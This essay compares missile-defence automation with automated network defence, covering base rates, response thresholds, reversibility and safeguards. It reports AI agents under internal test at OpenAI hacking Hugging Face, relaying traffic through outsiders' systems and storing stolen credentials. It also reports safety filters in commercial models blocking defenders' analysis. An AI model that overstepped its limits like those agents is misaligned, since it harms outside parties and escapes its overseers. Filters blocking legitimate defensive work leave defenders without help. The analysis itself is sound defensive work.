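Air defenders mostly worry about friendly aircraft that don't answer identification signals. Network defenders also have to worry about enemies who pass the identity check, as the intruders with valid passwords in CrowdStrike's figures did, because stealing an employee's password is usually much easier than obtaining an air force's encrypted codes.

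Since a login proves so little, security software also checks behaviour, much as Patriot's computer checks speed and altitude. Suppose an administrator connects to 40 computers at midnight, turns off the antivirus program on one of them and copies a large file. She may be repairing a fault, but an intruder who has stolen her password might use the same tools and type the same commands. The only difference would then be that someone asked the administrator to do the work, which a defender can't see in the commands. Patriot's problem is easier in this respect, because a jet and a missile are different objects and a better radar could in principle tell them apart.

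After an intrusion in July 2026, staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, tried to analyse the attacker's commands with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the filters could not distinguish someone responding to an attack from an attacker. This automatic defence obstructed the people it was supposed to help because they were handling the same material as the attacker. The staff switched to an open model on the company's own computers.

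Measurements from a working security centre suggest how common such cases are. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a paper about how people edit detection rules, cites a study by Yang and colleagues of a centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01 per cent of the alerts, or roughly two to 13 a day, came from true attacks. Another 27 per cent came from attempted attacks that didn't compromise anything, and 49 per cent were correct matches on activity that turned out to have a business reason.

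In that last group the detector worked as designed. The behaviour described in its rule did occur, but it was part of somebody's job. Similarly, the Tornado did meet Patriot's broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile.

The obvious remedy is to narrow the rule. If the backup program sets off an alert every night, someone can add an exclusion for the account it runs under. *The Exclusion Ratchet* distinguishes this from triage, in which an analyst sorts alerts a rule has already produced, because narrowing changes the rule permanently. In the words of the paper's subtitle, such suppression "accumulates and persists". An intruder who steals the backup account also gets its exclusion. An Aegis crew takes a similar risk when it excludes a corridor for returning aircraft, since an enemy missile could fly along the corridor too. But the crew should revise its rules when the ship moves to another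 region, while an exclusion in a network may outlast the program it was written for.

Networks also change faster than aircraft do. *Cyber C2* (Salmond, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Australia's defence research agency, says that defensive teams rarely find a network in its nominal configuration. A fighter flies at much the same speeds from one year to the next, but when a company moves its payroll to a new supplier, a connection that would have been suspicious a month earlier can become normal.

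### Base rates

The base rate is how common the thing you are looking for is among everything you examine. When Patriot was used in 2003, there were nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 friendly sorties. The Defense Science Board described this as a "4,000-to-1 friendly-to-enemy ratio", though it is closer to 4,600 to 1.

Even this understates the number of chances for a mistake, because several batteries could observe the same aircraft. With about 60 Patriot fire units deployed, the board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions, so even a very unlikely failure could lead to a shootdown. If every unit had seen every sortie, there would have been about 2.5 million observations and two shootdowns, or fewer than one shootdown per million observations. The true rate was higher because no battery could see the whole country. But a system with an error rate nearly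 that low could still have aimed two of its 11 engagements at its own side.

The same arithmetic applies to a network. Suppose a company records a million events a day, such as logins, connections and opened files, and ten of them are malicious. Its software detects 99 per cent of malicious events and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of harmless ones.

| | Events | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | About 10 |
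| Harmless | 999,990 | About 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | About 1,010 |

Only about 1 per cent of the alerts are real, so if the software had the authority to isolate a computer after every alert, it would be wrong about 99 times out of 100. The vendor could still truthfully say that it classifies 99.9 per cent of events correctly. Whether the company could accept that many wrong isolations depends on how much harm each one does.

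Bayes' rule shows where the 1 per cent comes from. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the rule in terms of odds:

odds that an alert is real = (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate) × odds before the alert.

Here the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate is 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990. An alert is strong evidence because it multiplies the odds of an attack by 990. But the odds before the alert were only 1 to 99,999, so the alert raises them only to about 1 to 101. Treating 990 as the odds of an attack after an alert is the mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

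The false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate, since even perfect detection would add only one real alert every ten days.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 91% |

Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for this kind of software, and that the rate it needs may in some cases be too low to achieve. A research survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), finds that base rates remain a main cause of alert fatigue two decades later. It also reports that about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts in one large centre were linked to true attacks. This is probably the same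 measurement by Yang and colleagues, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation. Other centres may have quite different figures.

A defender can sometimes choose to monitor a place where the base rate is higher. Suppose a company creates a decoy account that no employee has any reason to use. Nearly every login to it will be hostile. Safeguard's computers had the same advantage at the edge of space. An alert from the decoy account may justify an automatic response when an alert from the same software about the finance department does not.

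### Second alerts and waiting

The million-event example is too pessimistic in one way, because it judges each event alone, and a real intrusion usually leaves many traces. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because its software correlated several signals, and it later recovered more than 17,000 recorded events from its attacker. If a second detector with the same error rates also raises an alert about the same computer, and the two detectors err independently, the odds of a real attack rise by another factor of 990, to nearly 10 to 1. The probability rises from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent.

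The difficult part is getting independent evidence, as it was with the repeated missile reports before the F/A-18 shootdown. An administrator repairing a fault at midnight might set off both detectors for the same innocent reason, in which case the second alert adds very little evidence of an attack.

Waiting is another way to get more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is costly, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless, and proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to them. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but it helps only if friend and enemy will soon behave differently. An intruder who quietly reads email may look like an ordinary employee for weeks.

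### When the attacker wants a false alarm

So far the false alarms have been accidents. An attacker who knows how an automatic defence works can also cause one on purpose.

Suppose a company's firewall automatically blocks any address that appears to be attacking it. An attacker could forge traffic that seems to come from the company's payment provider, and the firewall would cut the provider off. Or suppose the company's software disables an account after ten wrong passwords. Anyone who knows the finance director's username could lock her out on the day she has to approve the payroll. Both attacks use the company's own defences against it, so the attacker doesn't have to break in.

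A false alarm about the payment provider may be very rare in ordinary traffic, but an attacker can cause one whenever he likes, so the base rate doesn't measure this danger. A vendor who has tested the software only on ordinary traffic can't tell the company how it will behave when someone is trying to fool it.

An enemy can trick a missile battery too, using decoys to make it waste interceptors. Tricking it into shooting down an airliner would be much harder, because the enemy would have to make the airliner look like a missile. A cyberattacker can usually forge a message with little effort.

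This argument rests more on how such rules work than on documented attacks. Hugging Face writes that it had to separate genuine impact from "decoy activity" when it reconstructed the intrusion it suffered, so attackers do leave misleading traces, but it doesn't say that these were meant to provoke a response. In *Cyber C2*, Salmond and colleagues warn that small changes by a defensive team can accidentally cut off critical services or permanently destroy data. This gives the argument some indirect support, because an attacker has a reason to provoke such mistakes. The company could forbid its firewall to block the payment provider automatically, but then an attacker who broke into the provider would have a route that the firewall wouldn't automatically block.

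### Feaver and Geers on authority in advance

The best-known worry about attribution comes from a comparison with nuclear command, not with Patriot. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017), Feaver and Geers ask when political leaders should authorise commanders in advance to act in cyberspace. The title quotes an American instruction based on President Eisenhower's 1957 authorisation for the armed forces to use nuclear weapons if there was no time to get his decision. From his presidency to Gerald Ford's, up to seven senior commanders had authority to launch nuclear weapons.

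Their argument has five premises. Three favour authority in advance, and two count against it.

| Premise | In nuclear war | In cyber conflict | Favours authority in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | An attack could arrive before the president decided | An attack often does its damage before a commander can gather evidence | Yes |
| Surprise | A first strike could kill the president or cut communications | Attackers use methods that nobody has seen before | Yes |
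| Specialisation | Only certain people had enough training | Many political leaders don't understand the technology | Yes |
| Attribution | "Ballistic missiles have a return address" | The trail often ends at a hacked and abandoned computer | No |
| Impact | An attack could destroy the country | An attack does far less harm, and its effects are often temporary | No |

Feaver and Geers conclude that any such authority should be mainly defensive. Defenders can stop most attacks, at least temporarily, by finding and isolating the malicious code, without knowing who sent it. They may not need new authority to do this, since system administrators are already allowed to protect their own networks. Feaver and Geers would require the government to identify the attacker before any significant retaliation.

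Of the premises, speed supports giving machines the most authority. Feaver and Geers write that some automation is inevitable because even a commander with advance permission may be too slow. But they also write that cyber operations typically move at human speed, through many steps at which a defender can intervene. Both can be true of the same ransomware attack, in which case speed justifies automating only the response to the last stage.

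Surprise is a weaker argument for authorizing responses in advance than it seems, because nobody can write precise conditions for responding to an attack they cannot foresee. Feaver and Geers accept that the permission might therefore have to be looser than the nuclear one. But a looser permission would also allow responses to more activity that is harmless. Aegis crews already face this trade-off when they write doctrine statements.

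Specialisation is a reason to let experts decide, not machines. A government could satisfy it completely by giving the authority to a skilled analyst.

The impact premise is the most likely to become outdated. Feaver and Geers qualified it themselves, writing that cyber attacks don't pose an apocalyptic threat "at least not yet". If attacks on power grids became more destructive, this part of the case against advance authority would weaken, but the problem of attribution would remain.

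### Whether attribution separates cyber from air defence

Feaver and Geers are right that attribution is harder in cyberspace than it was for nuclear missiles. But knowing who launched a missile matters to someone who wants to retaliate, while a Patriot crew only wants to stop it. The interceptor would hit the missile whether the launcher belonged to the Iraqi army, a militia or a mutinous ally.

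Defenders can also contain an attack without knowing who is behind it, as long as they know how it got in. Disabling a stolen account keeps out a spy, a criminal gang or a bored teenager equally well. In 2008 someone got malicious code onto the systems of US Central Command. The Pentagon suspected a foreign intelligence service, perhaps Russia's, but could not identify the culprit precisely. But it knew the code had arrived on a USB flash drive, so it banned flash drives from its systems worldwide.

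Attribution can still improve containment, because an investigator who recognises the work of a particular group may know where else in the network to look. But she can, and usually should, isolate the first computer before she knows who attacked it.

Attribution becomes essential when a defender goes beyond stopping an attack and strikes back at its source, in the air as well as in cyberspace. The F-16 pilot who fired on a Patriot radar in 2003 was right that it had targeted him but wrong about whose it was. Attribution is harder for cyber defenders, because attackers routinely work through other people's computers.

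Nuclear planners didn't fully solve this problem either, even though a missile attack could be traced to its source. Anyone who authorises retaliation in advance has to choose the target before knowing who will attack. Feaver and Geers describe a plan that provided, under certain circumstances, for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president had been killed or could not be found. Commanders following it might have attacked China for something the Soviet Union had done. In October 1968 Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended changing the instructions so that the response could be limited to one of the two.

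### The Hugging Face intrusion

In the Hugging Face intrusion, containment and attribution happened at different times. The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing internally. The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion and says that it doesn't know which AI model carried it out |
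| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert about one of its tests, with no apparent link to Hugging Face |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents may have been involved |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

By 16 July Hugging Face had removed the attacker from its systems, rebuilt the affected computers and replaced the stolen credentials, all without knowing who the attacker was. OpenAI (2026) agrees that Hugging Face had stopped the activity and begun containment before the two companies' teams connected. One of the improvements Hugging Face promised was that a serious alert would reach a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week. The attack had begun on a Saturday, and a faster alert would have helped the company more that weekend than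 the attacker's name.

Attribution took until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and it required both companies' records. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and got in touch. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also come across the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. (Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, citing Reuters, puts OpenAI's discovery slightly earlier, on the weekend of 18 and 19 July.)

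This was an unusually favourable case for attribution, because OpenAI investigated itself and admitted what it found, which a criminal gang would not have done. But attribution was also harder in one way, because nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack. Even a complete list of people with a motive to attack Hugging Face would not have helped. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI apparently didn't know that its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed it. On 17 July, OpenAI was asking Hugging Face about the attack as a worried customer.

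Knowing who was responsible made counteraction less necessary in this case. Once the companies knew, OpenAI shut down the tests that had produced the attack, which Hugging Face could not have done from its own network. Feaver and Geers similarly recommend responding to attacks from abroad by contacting the administrators and police in the other country before considering a strike.

### Striking back through other people's computers

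Suppose instead that Hugging Face had given software the authority to counterattack, and that the software had found the name of OpenAI's server on 12 July. OpenAI might have been attacking, an intruder might have broken into OpenAI and been attacking from there, or an attacker might have planted the name to put the blame on OpenAI, which is called a false flag. The first explanation turned out to be closest to the truth, but nobody could have established that from the server name alone.

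False flags are more dangerous when the response is automatic. An attacker who wanted two companies or countries to fight each other could forge an attack from one so that the other's software retaliates. Feaver and Geers warn that a false flag may deceive defenders, but they expect the attacker's identity to be clear from the circumstances in a real cyber war, as they think it was when Estonia was attacked in 2007. That is reasonable for a government that knows which country it has been quarrelling with, but software that responds within seconds to network activity may not have that information.

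Feaver and Geers don't think that a defender always has to identify the attacker before striking back. They would sometimes allow US Cyber Command to act against the "proximate source", the computer from which the attack arrives, even if its owner is innocent. They describe several options, which become more drastic:

- discard the malicious traffic before it reaches its target
- stop the malicious program on the attacking computer and leave its other programs running
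- shut the computer down
- in extreme cases, destroy it physically.

Discarding the traffic is close to ordinary containment. The other options require the defender to know what else the computer does. Feaver and Geers point out that attackers can work from servers that support public health, and that disrupting one could lead to war crimes charges. A crew deciding whether to shoot down a hijacked airliner faces a similar problem. Even if it is certain about the threat and knows who the hijackers are, shooting down the plane would also kill the passengers.

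The agents that attacked Hugging Face also used outsiders' computers and accounts. According to OpenAI's technical report, they relayed traffic through an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company. They kept stolen material in an account held by a customer of another, unnamed company. A counterattack on the proximate source could have shut down the Modal customer's application, although the customer's only mistake was leaving it open to the public.

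Deleting stolen files from an intruder's storage, perhaps the mildest form of counteraction, could also have done harm in this case. The files in the outside account included the credentials that led OpenAI to contact Hugging Face on 20 July. Software that found the account earlier and automatically deleted everything in it would have destroyed some of the best evidence of who was responsible.

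## Reversibility: what a wrong response costs

An analyst can reconnect a wrongly isolated computer in minutes, but deleted evidence may be gone for good. Even an action that is easy to undo can do lasting harm, so it helps to ask whether anyone can restore the earlier state, how long that takes, and what harm remains afterwards.

| Action | Can anyone restore the earlier state? | How long it takes | Harm that remains |
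|---|---|---|---|
| Firing an interceptor | No, though an operator may abort it before impact | Never, after impact | Deaths and a lost aircraft |
| Isolating a laptop | Yes | Minutes, once someone notices | Interrupted work |
| Disabling an account | Yes, if an administrator can still log in | Minutes, once someone notices | Missed messages and deadlines |
| Blocking a payment service | Yes | Minutes, once someone notices | Lost sales |
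| Deleting a file | Only from a copy | Minutes to days | Any work done since the last copy |
| Counteraction against an outside server | Perhaps, but usually only its owner can | The defender may never know | Harm to the owner and the server's other users |

Aborting an interceptor stops the action before it is complete, which is different from undoing it. After impact, nobody can bring back the aircraft or its crew.

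Isolating a laptop is much easier to undo. In May 2026 Microsoft began trialling a feature of Defender, its security software, that automatically isolates employees' computers from the network. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that the isolation ends after a set time, and that an operator can end it sooner. Re-enabling a disabled account takes a few clicks, according to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, but somebody with the right permissions has to be able to do it.

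The payment service does well on the first two measures and badly on the third. An administrator can remove a firewall rule in seconds, but a customer who couldn't pay may already have bought from a competitor.

Whether a deletion can be undone depends on whether a copy of the data exists. *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a report from CSET and the Alan Turing Institute (Lohn, Knack et al., 2023), names temporarily stopping a service and permanently wiping a computer as examples of risky actions. These two actions differ greatly in how reversible they are.

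A defender who uses counteraction doesn't control the repair. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) describes a NATO research group's design for software that would defend military vehicles and aircraft. The software would be allowed to take destructive actions only on the computer where it runs. Civilian authorities have also been careful. When the US government took down Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers, in 2011, it needed the users' authorisation to remove the malicious software from their machines, according to Feaver and Geers.

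### When to act without waiting

Whether to act before a person has reviewed an alert depends on three quantities:

- p, the chance that the alert is right
- B, the harm avoided by acting at once instead of after the review
- C, the harm of acting at once on a false alert.

Acting at once avoids B if the alert is right and costs C if it is false. On average, it gains pB and loses (1 − p)C, so it is worthwhile if

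pB > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C / (B + C).

The right-hand side is the threshold that p has to exceed, and p depends heavily on the base rate. B includes only the harm done while the defender waits. If an analyst would have acted in time anyway, B is zero and the threshold is 100 per cent, so there is no reason to skip the review.

The figures below are invented.

| | Laptop | Payment server |
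|---|---|---|
| B | $20,000 | $300,000 |
| C | $200 | $500,000 |
| Threshold | 200 ÷ 20,200, or about 1% | 500,000 ÷ 800,000, or 62.5% |
| Average result of acting at once if p is 50% | Gain of $9,900 | Loss of $100,000 |

If the company wrongly isolates the laptop, one employee loses an hour or two of work. If it wrongly isolates the payment server, it can't take payments. So an alert with an even chance of being right justifies an automatic response on the laptop but not on the server.

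A threshold of 1 per cent is very low. In the earlier example of a company that records a million events a day, about 1 per cent of the alerts were real. If every alert concerned a different laptop, automatic isolation would roughly break even. It would save about $200,000 a day by stopping ten intrusions and lose about $200,000 by interrupting 1,000 innocent employees. Few companies would accept that. Most would probably find that $200 is a fair estimate of the cost of interrupting one employee, but too low for each of 1,000 interrupted on the same day.

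Software can sometimes raise p by waiting briefly before it acts. In an example Microsoft published from the direct-selling company QNET, Defender isolated a computer 128 seconds after the first alert. It spent 102 of those seconds comparing the alerts and choosing a response. Microsoft selected this single success, and nobody knows what the attacker would have done during a human review, so we can't determine B from it.

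Microsoft says that Defender's automatic containment is right at least 99 per cent of the time. If so, the rule would allow an automatic response unless C were more than 99 times B, and the payment server would easily qualify for one. But the 99 per cent is Microsoft's own measurement, and one company's payment server may behave unlike anything in the data Microsoft used. Microsoft's trial version isolates only workstations, which is more cautious than the arithmetic requires.

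The rule also assumes that the analyst reviewing the response decides correctly. An analyst who approves every request would still isolate the healthy laptop, only later. Isolating it immediately then does almost no extra harm, so C is close to zero and the rule favours automatic response. That conclusion is sound if the review stays this poor, but the company might do better to fix the review.

Lohn and colleagues suggest that the right level of autonomy could depend on how complex an action is and how much harm an error would do (C). B also matters. Kott and colleagues accept that their software might break a friendly computer or delete important data, but write that a military has to balance this risk against the death or destruction the enemy could cause if the software did nothing. A large C can be acceptable on a battlefield where B is larger.

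### How quick rollback lowers the threshold

A wrong response often does more harm the longer it lasts. Suppose the $500,000 for the payment server comes from a five-hour outage at $100,000 an hour. If the company could reverse the mistake sooner, both C and the threshold would fall.

| Time until the server is back | C | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | $500,000 | 62.5% |
| 1 hour | $100,000 | 25% |
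| 30 minutes | $50,000 | 14% |
| 6 minutes | $10,000 | 3% |

An alert that is right half the time would justify an automatic response in every row but the first, because the company has become better at correcting the detector's mistakes, even though the detector hasn't improved.

These times run until the server works again, and noticing the mistake may take up most of them. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a paper for the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, examines how automatic containment can disrupt a company. One of its examples is a real incident from the spring of 2025, recounted in CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026). An employee had typed her password into a fraudulent website. Within minutes Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices.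 The analysts didn't realise their own software was doing this, so they thought the attacker was spreading through the network and called in the company's security leadership. Defender was right that time, but the same confusion would have delayed anyone trying to reverse a mistake.

A time limit solves part of this problem, because it ends a wrong isolation even if nobody notices the mistake. Yazdinejad and colleagues propose that automatic actions expire unless a person renews them. However, a time limit also reconnects infected computers. If nobody has looked at the case by then, the intruder may be able to carry on, so the limit lowers B as well as C.

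Reviewing a mistaken shootdown afterwards cannot lower C, because all of the harm happens on impact. Aborting the missile could help, but only if someone recognises the error during its flight, which may last only seconds.

A crew still doesn't have to be certain before it fires. Suppose that a real missile would kill ten people if the crew waited, and that firing by mistake would kill an aircrew of two. The threshold would be 2 ÷ 12, or about 17 per cent. This treats a death from the crew's own missile as no worse than a death from the enemy's, which many people would dispute. Unlike the company, the crew can't make a doubtful decision safer by correcting it quickly, so it has to improve p before it fires.

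### Whether mistakes in a network are cheap

Feaver and Geers write that "blocking malicious data is far easier than shooting down a ballistic missile", and think governments should find it easy to authorise defensive automatic responses in advance. Microsoft tells customers worried about disruption that their security teams can undo every automatic action. Both views are reasonable when a response affects a single laptop. But TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender 365* warns that a mistaken automatic response could be as disruptive as a real attack, and this has already happened.

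On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee sent its customers an update with a mistaken rule. On some computers running Windows XP, the rule identified svchost.exe, a file Windows needs, as a virus, according to US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010). McAfee's software then tried to remove the file, and the computers lost their network connections or kept restarting.

A software update shut down about 8,000 of the 25,000 computers in the University of Michigan's health system and medical school, Reed (2010) reported that day in *Software update shuts down thousands of University of Michigan Health System*. More would have gone down if the university's staff had not stopped the update remotely.

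McAfee said the mistake affected less than 0.5 per cent of its business customers, according to InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup*. That figure counts customers, not computers, and one customer can have many computers. InformationWeek also repeats a second-hand report that 50,000 computers at one multinational were restarting repeatedly.

On the first measure, this mistake was reversible, because each affected computer needed only one file back. The problem was the second measure. McAfee's central management tool had spread the bad rule quickly but couldn't withdraw it, because the affected computers were no longer on the network, according to DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*. Two days later, McAfee offered a repair tool that customers could carry from machine to machine. BetaNews' *One very false positive* points out that many people would have carried it on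 a USB drive, but USB also depended on the missing file.

If a technician needs half an hour per computer, repairing 8,000 computers takes 4,000 hours, or two full working weeks for a team of 50. These repair times are invented, but a security manager quoted by The Register (2010) said his team had so far restored only about 5 per cent of his company's disabled computers. About 30 per cent of all the company's computers were affected, partly because administrators had disconnected working ones as a precaution.

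Vendors have corrected some recent mistakes much more easily. In May 2026 Defender quarantined two genuine root certificates, which computers use to check that websites and programs are authentic, and a later update restored them (iTnews, *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups*, 2026). In February a misclassified file set off false alerts for customers of the security company SentinelOne. The company then told its software on all customers' machines to accept the file (SentinelOne, *Elevated False Positive Alert Activity*, 2026). In both cases the computers could still receive updates, so the vendor could send the correction the same way it had sent the mistake. McAfee's error was much worse because it stopped computers from receiving the correction that way.

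### Many machines at once

Applying the decision rule to one alert at a time can hide the harm from a mistake that affects many machines at once. Suppose a company with 10,000 laptops expects 10,000 wrong isolations a year. If these are spread evenly, the help desk gets about 27 a day, which it can handle. If they all happen on one Monday morning, nobody can work, and there are no spare laptops to lend. The Michigan hospitals coped partly because two-thirds of their computers still worked and staff could share them. C should therefore include every machine that a single rule can affect at once, not just the one that raised the alert.

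A network can be more dangerous than a missile battery in how quickly and how often it can repeat a mistake. The Patriot batteries of 2003 all used classification criteria that were too broad, but a battery could act on them only when an aircraft flew past in a way that matched, and it had a limited number of interceptors. A rule for 8,000 computers can find the same harmless file on all of them within minutes, and it has no comparable limit on how many times it can act.

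A software agent could cause the same trouble without a faulty rule. Lohn and colleagues warn that an agent whose only goal is to keep malware off every system might achieve it by turning them all off.

An attacker could also try to provoke a shared mistake. Enriquez tested this on a small network with 18 user accounts. He imitated an intruder working through several accounts until Defender was confident it was seeing an attack. According to CSO Online, Defender then disabled all 18 accounts, including the domain administrator's. This cut off access to the domain, the system that manages the network's accounts and logins. Each account was easy to re-enable in principle, but the administrator who would normally have done it was locked out too.

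The attack might do much less damage in a company with thousands of accounts and several administrators. Johannes Ullrich, SANS's dean of research, said that such tools need careful tuning because attackers can otherwise delay the response by disrupting administrators' accounts. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper. It advises customers to leave the feature on and to exclude particular users or devices only when they have a specific need, partly because staff can reverse any action at any time. Enriquez's result weakens that reason, because it shows a way to prevent the staff who need to reverse an action from doing so.

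### Patients and machinery

When a computer supports something physical, reconnecting it may not undo the harm. In October 2026, a cybersecurity incident led the University of New Mexico's health system to send ambulances to other hospitals and cancel appointments at more than 30 clinics, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026). A mistaken response that took down the same systems could force a hospital to do the same, and restoring the network would not reverse any harm to patients whose treatment was delayed.

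McAfee's mistake had already disrupted emergency care in 2010. Several emergency rooms in Rhode Island turned away patients without serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines*. A university spokeswoman in Michigan said that day that the outage had not compromised anyone's care, though some departments had to use paper. It was probably too early for her to know about delayed treatment.

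Industrial plants have a similar problem, because a physical process doesn't stop when its computer is disconnected from the network. A chemical reactor may keep heating while its operators can't see the temperature. Yazdinejad and colleagues warn that isolating an electricity substation could also disrupt neighbouring systems, possibly across a border, though they cite no recorded case of this.

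### Lost evidence and warned intruders

A response can also destroy evidence. The programs running on a computer, and sometimes the intruder's passwords, exist only in its working memory, which loses its contents when someone cuts the power. Robert Enderle, a consultant quoted by CSO Online, says people used to pull the plug by instinct, but that isolating the computer and leaving it on preserves this evidence. When it can, a company should usually isolate a computer rather than shut it down or wipe it.

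Any visible response may also warn the intruder that the defenders have noticed him. If he loses access to one computer, he may switch to another stolen account or start encrypting files early. Microsoft says that isolating only the device or only the user "leaves gaps", so an intruder may well have another way in. Kott and colleagues want their defensive software to stay hidden because malware that detected it would try to destroy it. These are good reasons to expect intruders to react, but they don't show how often a response has made an attack worse.

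Both harms arise mainly when the alert is right. If it is false, there is no intruder to warn and usually little evidence worth keeping. In the decision rule, they therefore reduce B, the benefit of acting at once, and hardly change C. A defender who is certain of one foothold but expects the intruder to have five may do better to watch quietly until she has found them all.

### Small errors and careless delegation

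Making mistakes cheaper could increase the total harm, because managers may give software more authority without testing it properly if each mistake seems small. Suppose a company's software makes ten wrong isolations a year at $5,000 each, or $50,000 in total. The company then introduces quick rollback, which cuts the cost of each mistake to $200. Reassured, it lets the software act on far weaker alerts, and the number of mistakes rises to 1,000 a year, at a total cost of $200,000.

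The company has still made a good decision if the wider authority also stops intrusions that would have cost more than the extra $150,000. It would be careless if organisations with quick rollback gave software more authority than their own estimates of p, B and C justified, or stopped making such estimates. Comparing the same organisations before and after they introduced rollback would help show whether this happens, as long as the comparison measured total harm and not just the harm per mistake.

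Some of the data probably exists. Defender lists its automatic actions in one place, so a company could count how many its staff reversed and how long each reversal took. But the count would miss some mistakes. If a laptop is disconnected by mistake and a timer reconnects it after an hour, its owner may blame the wifi and never report the problem.

There is already some evidence of the temptation. Microsoft acknowledges that security teams may hesitate to allow automatic action, and cites the ability to undo it as one reason they needn't. That argument may persuade some customers to delegate more, but it doesn't show that they do so carelessly.

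A run of apparent successes may be enough to make people delegate carelessly to machines. The Army made automatic engagement Patriot's default after the 1991 war, even though nobody can undo a shootdown. Reversibility may therefore not be the main cause of careless delegation, though it could add to it by keeping mistakes small enough to overlook. To separate the effects of apparent success and reversibility, a study would have to compare reversible and irreversible actions for which people knew of equally few errors.

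## Which safeguards carry over to cyber response

A company that wants to delegate carefully can start from air defence safeguards. Missile crews had some of these before 2003, and the shootdowns showed that they needed others.

| Safeguard in air defence | Equivalent in a network | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Written limits on targets, place and duration | A document naming the machines, triggers, actions and expiry date | Yes, with an added limit on numbers |
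| Automatic mode only for threats that require it | Automatic isolation only for a few fast attacks | Yes, but a company rarely gets a warning |
| A display of the current mode | One list of what all the software may do and has just done | Partly, because many products act separately |
| A hold that no ambiguous order can release | Withholding the permissions the software needs to act | Yes, but an intruder may tamper with it |
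| A second source of identification | Records kept outside the security software | Partly, because they are easier to forge |
| Training with unannounced surprises | Wrong recommendations planted among real ones | Yes, and more easily |
| Operational tests that go off script | Staged attacks that also try to provoke wrong responses | Yes, but the results go out of date sooner |
| A planned way to withdraw authority | A return to human approval, one group of machines at a time | Yes, if the company keeps enough analysts |

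### Limits on what the software may do

Written limits, such as the doctrine statements on Aegis, confine an automatic mode to the kind of case people had in mind when they authorised it. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, applies a similar idea to autonomous weapons in general. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator.

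In a network, the limits would specify the machines covered, the triggers, the permitted actions and an expiry date. Yazdinejad and colleagues describe a typical arrangement in an electricity grid, where software may isolate part of the network or block traffic, but needs a person's authorisation to operate physical switches or change the logic of the relays that protect the equipment.

Location is harder to define in a network than at sea. The sector between 270° and 360° is fixed, but which machines count as "office laptops" depends on the company's inventory. If someone in finance runs the invoicing database on an old laptop, the software will treat it like any other office laptop. The company also needs to set a maximum number of actions, because its software isn't limited by a supply of interceptors as Aegis and Patriot are.

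The limits should also be outside the software they restrain, especially if that software is an AI model. ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, points out in a 2026 paper on lethal weapons that Aegis and Patriot follow fixed if-then logic, so engineers can trace why they fired. A model trained on data can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar surroundings, and its designers can't reliably predict when. A company that instructs an agent never to isolate a server depends on the agent to interpret and obey that instruction. A simple rule elsewhere in the network that rejects every request to isolate a server works whatever the agent concludes.

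Reserving automatic mode for the threats that require it prevents machine errors in cases a person could have handled. In a related distinction, the Department of Defense normally requires three senior officials to approve new autonomous weapons, but exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base or vessel against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The cyber equivalent is to allow automatic isolation for bulk encryption, for example, but send a strange login to an analyst.

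Unlike a ship's captain, a company seldom knows when to expect an attack, so its rule for how much authority to give the software has to depend mainly on what the intruder is doing, though it could also depend on who is at work. At night, someone has to wake the analyst, so more attacks are too fast for her, and wrongly isolating a laptop matters less when its owner is asleep. The company might give the software more authority between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., as long as it allows for the backups and updates that run at those hours and can look like attacks.

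### Showing the mode and holding fire

When a system displays its current mode, an officer doesn't have to remember it, as the tactical director had to when he gave the "ready" order in 2003. The Department of Defense requires controls that clearly indicate what operators must do themselves and "which actions the system will perform".

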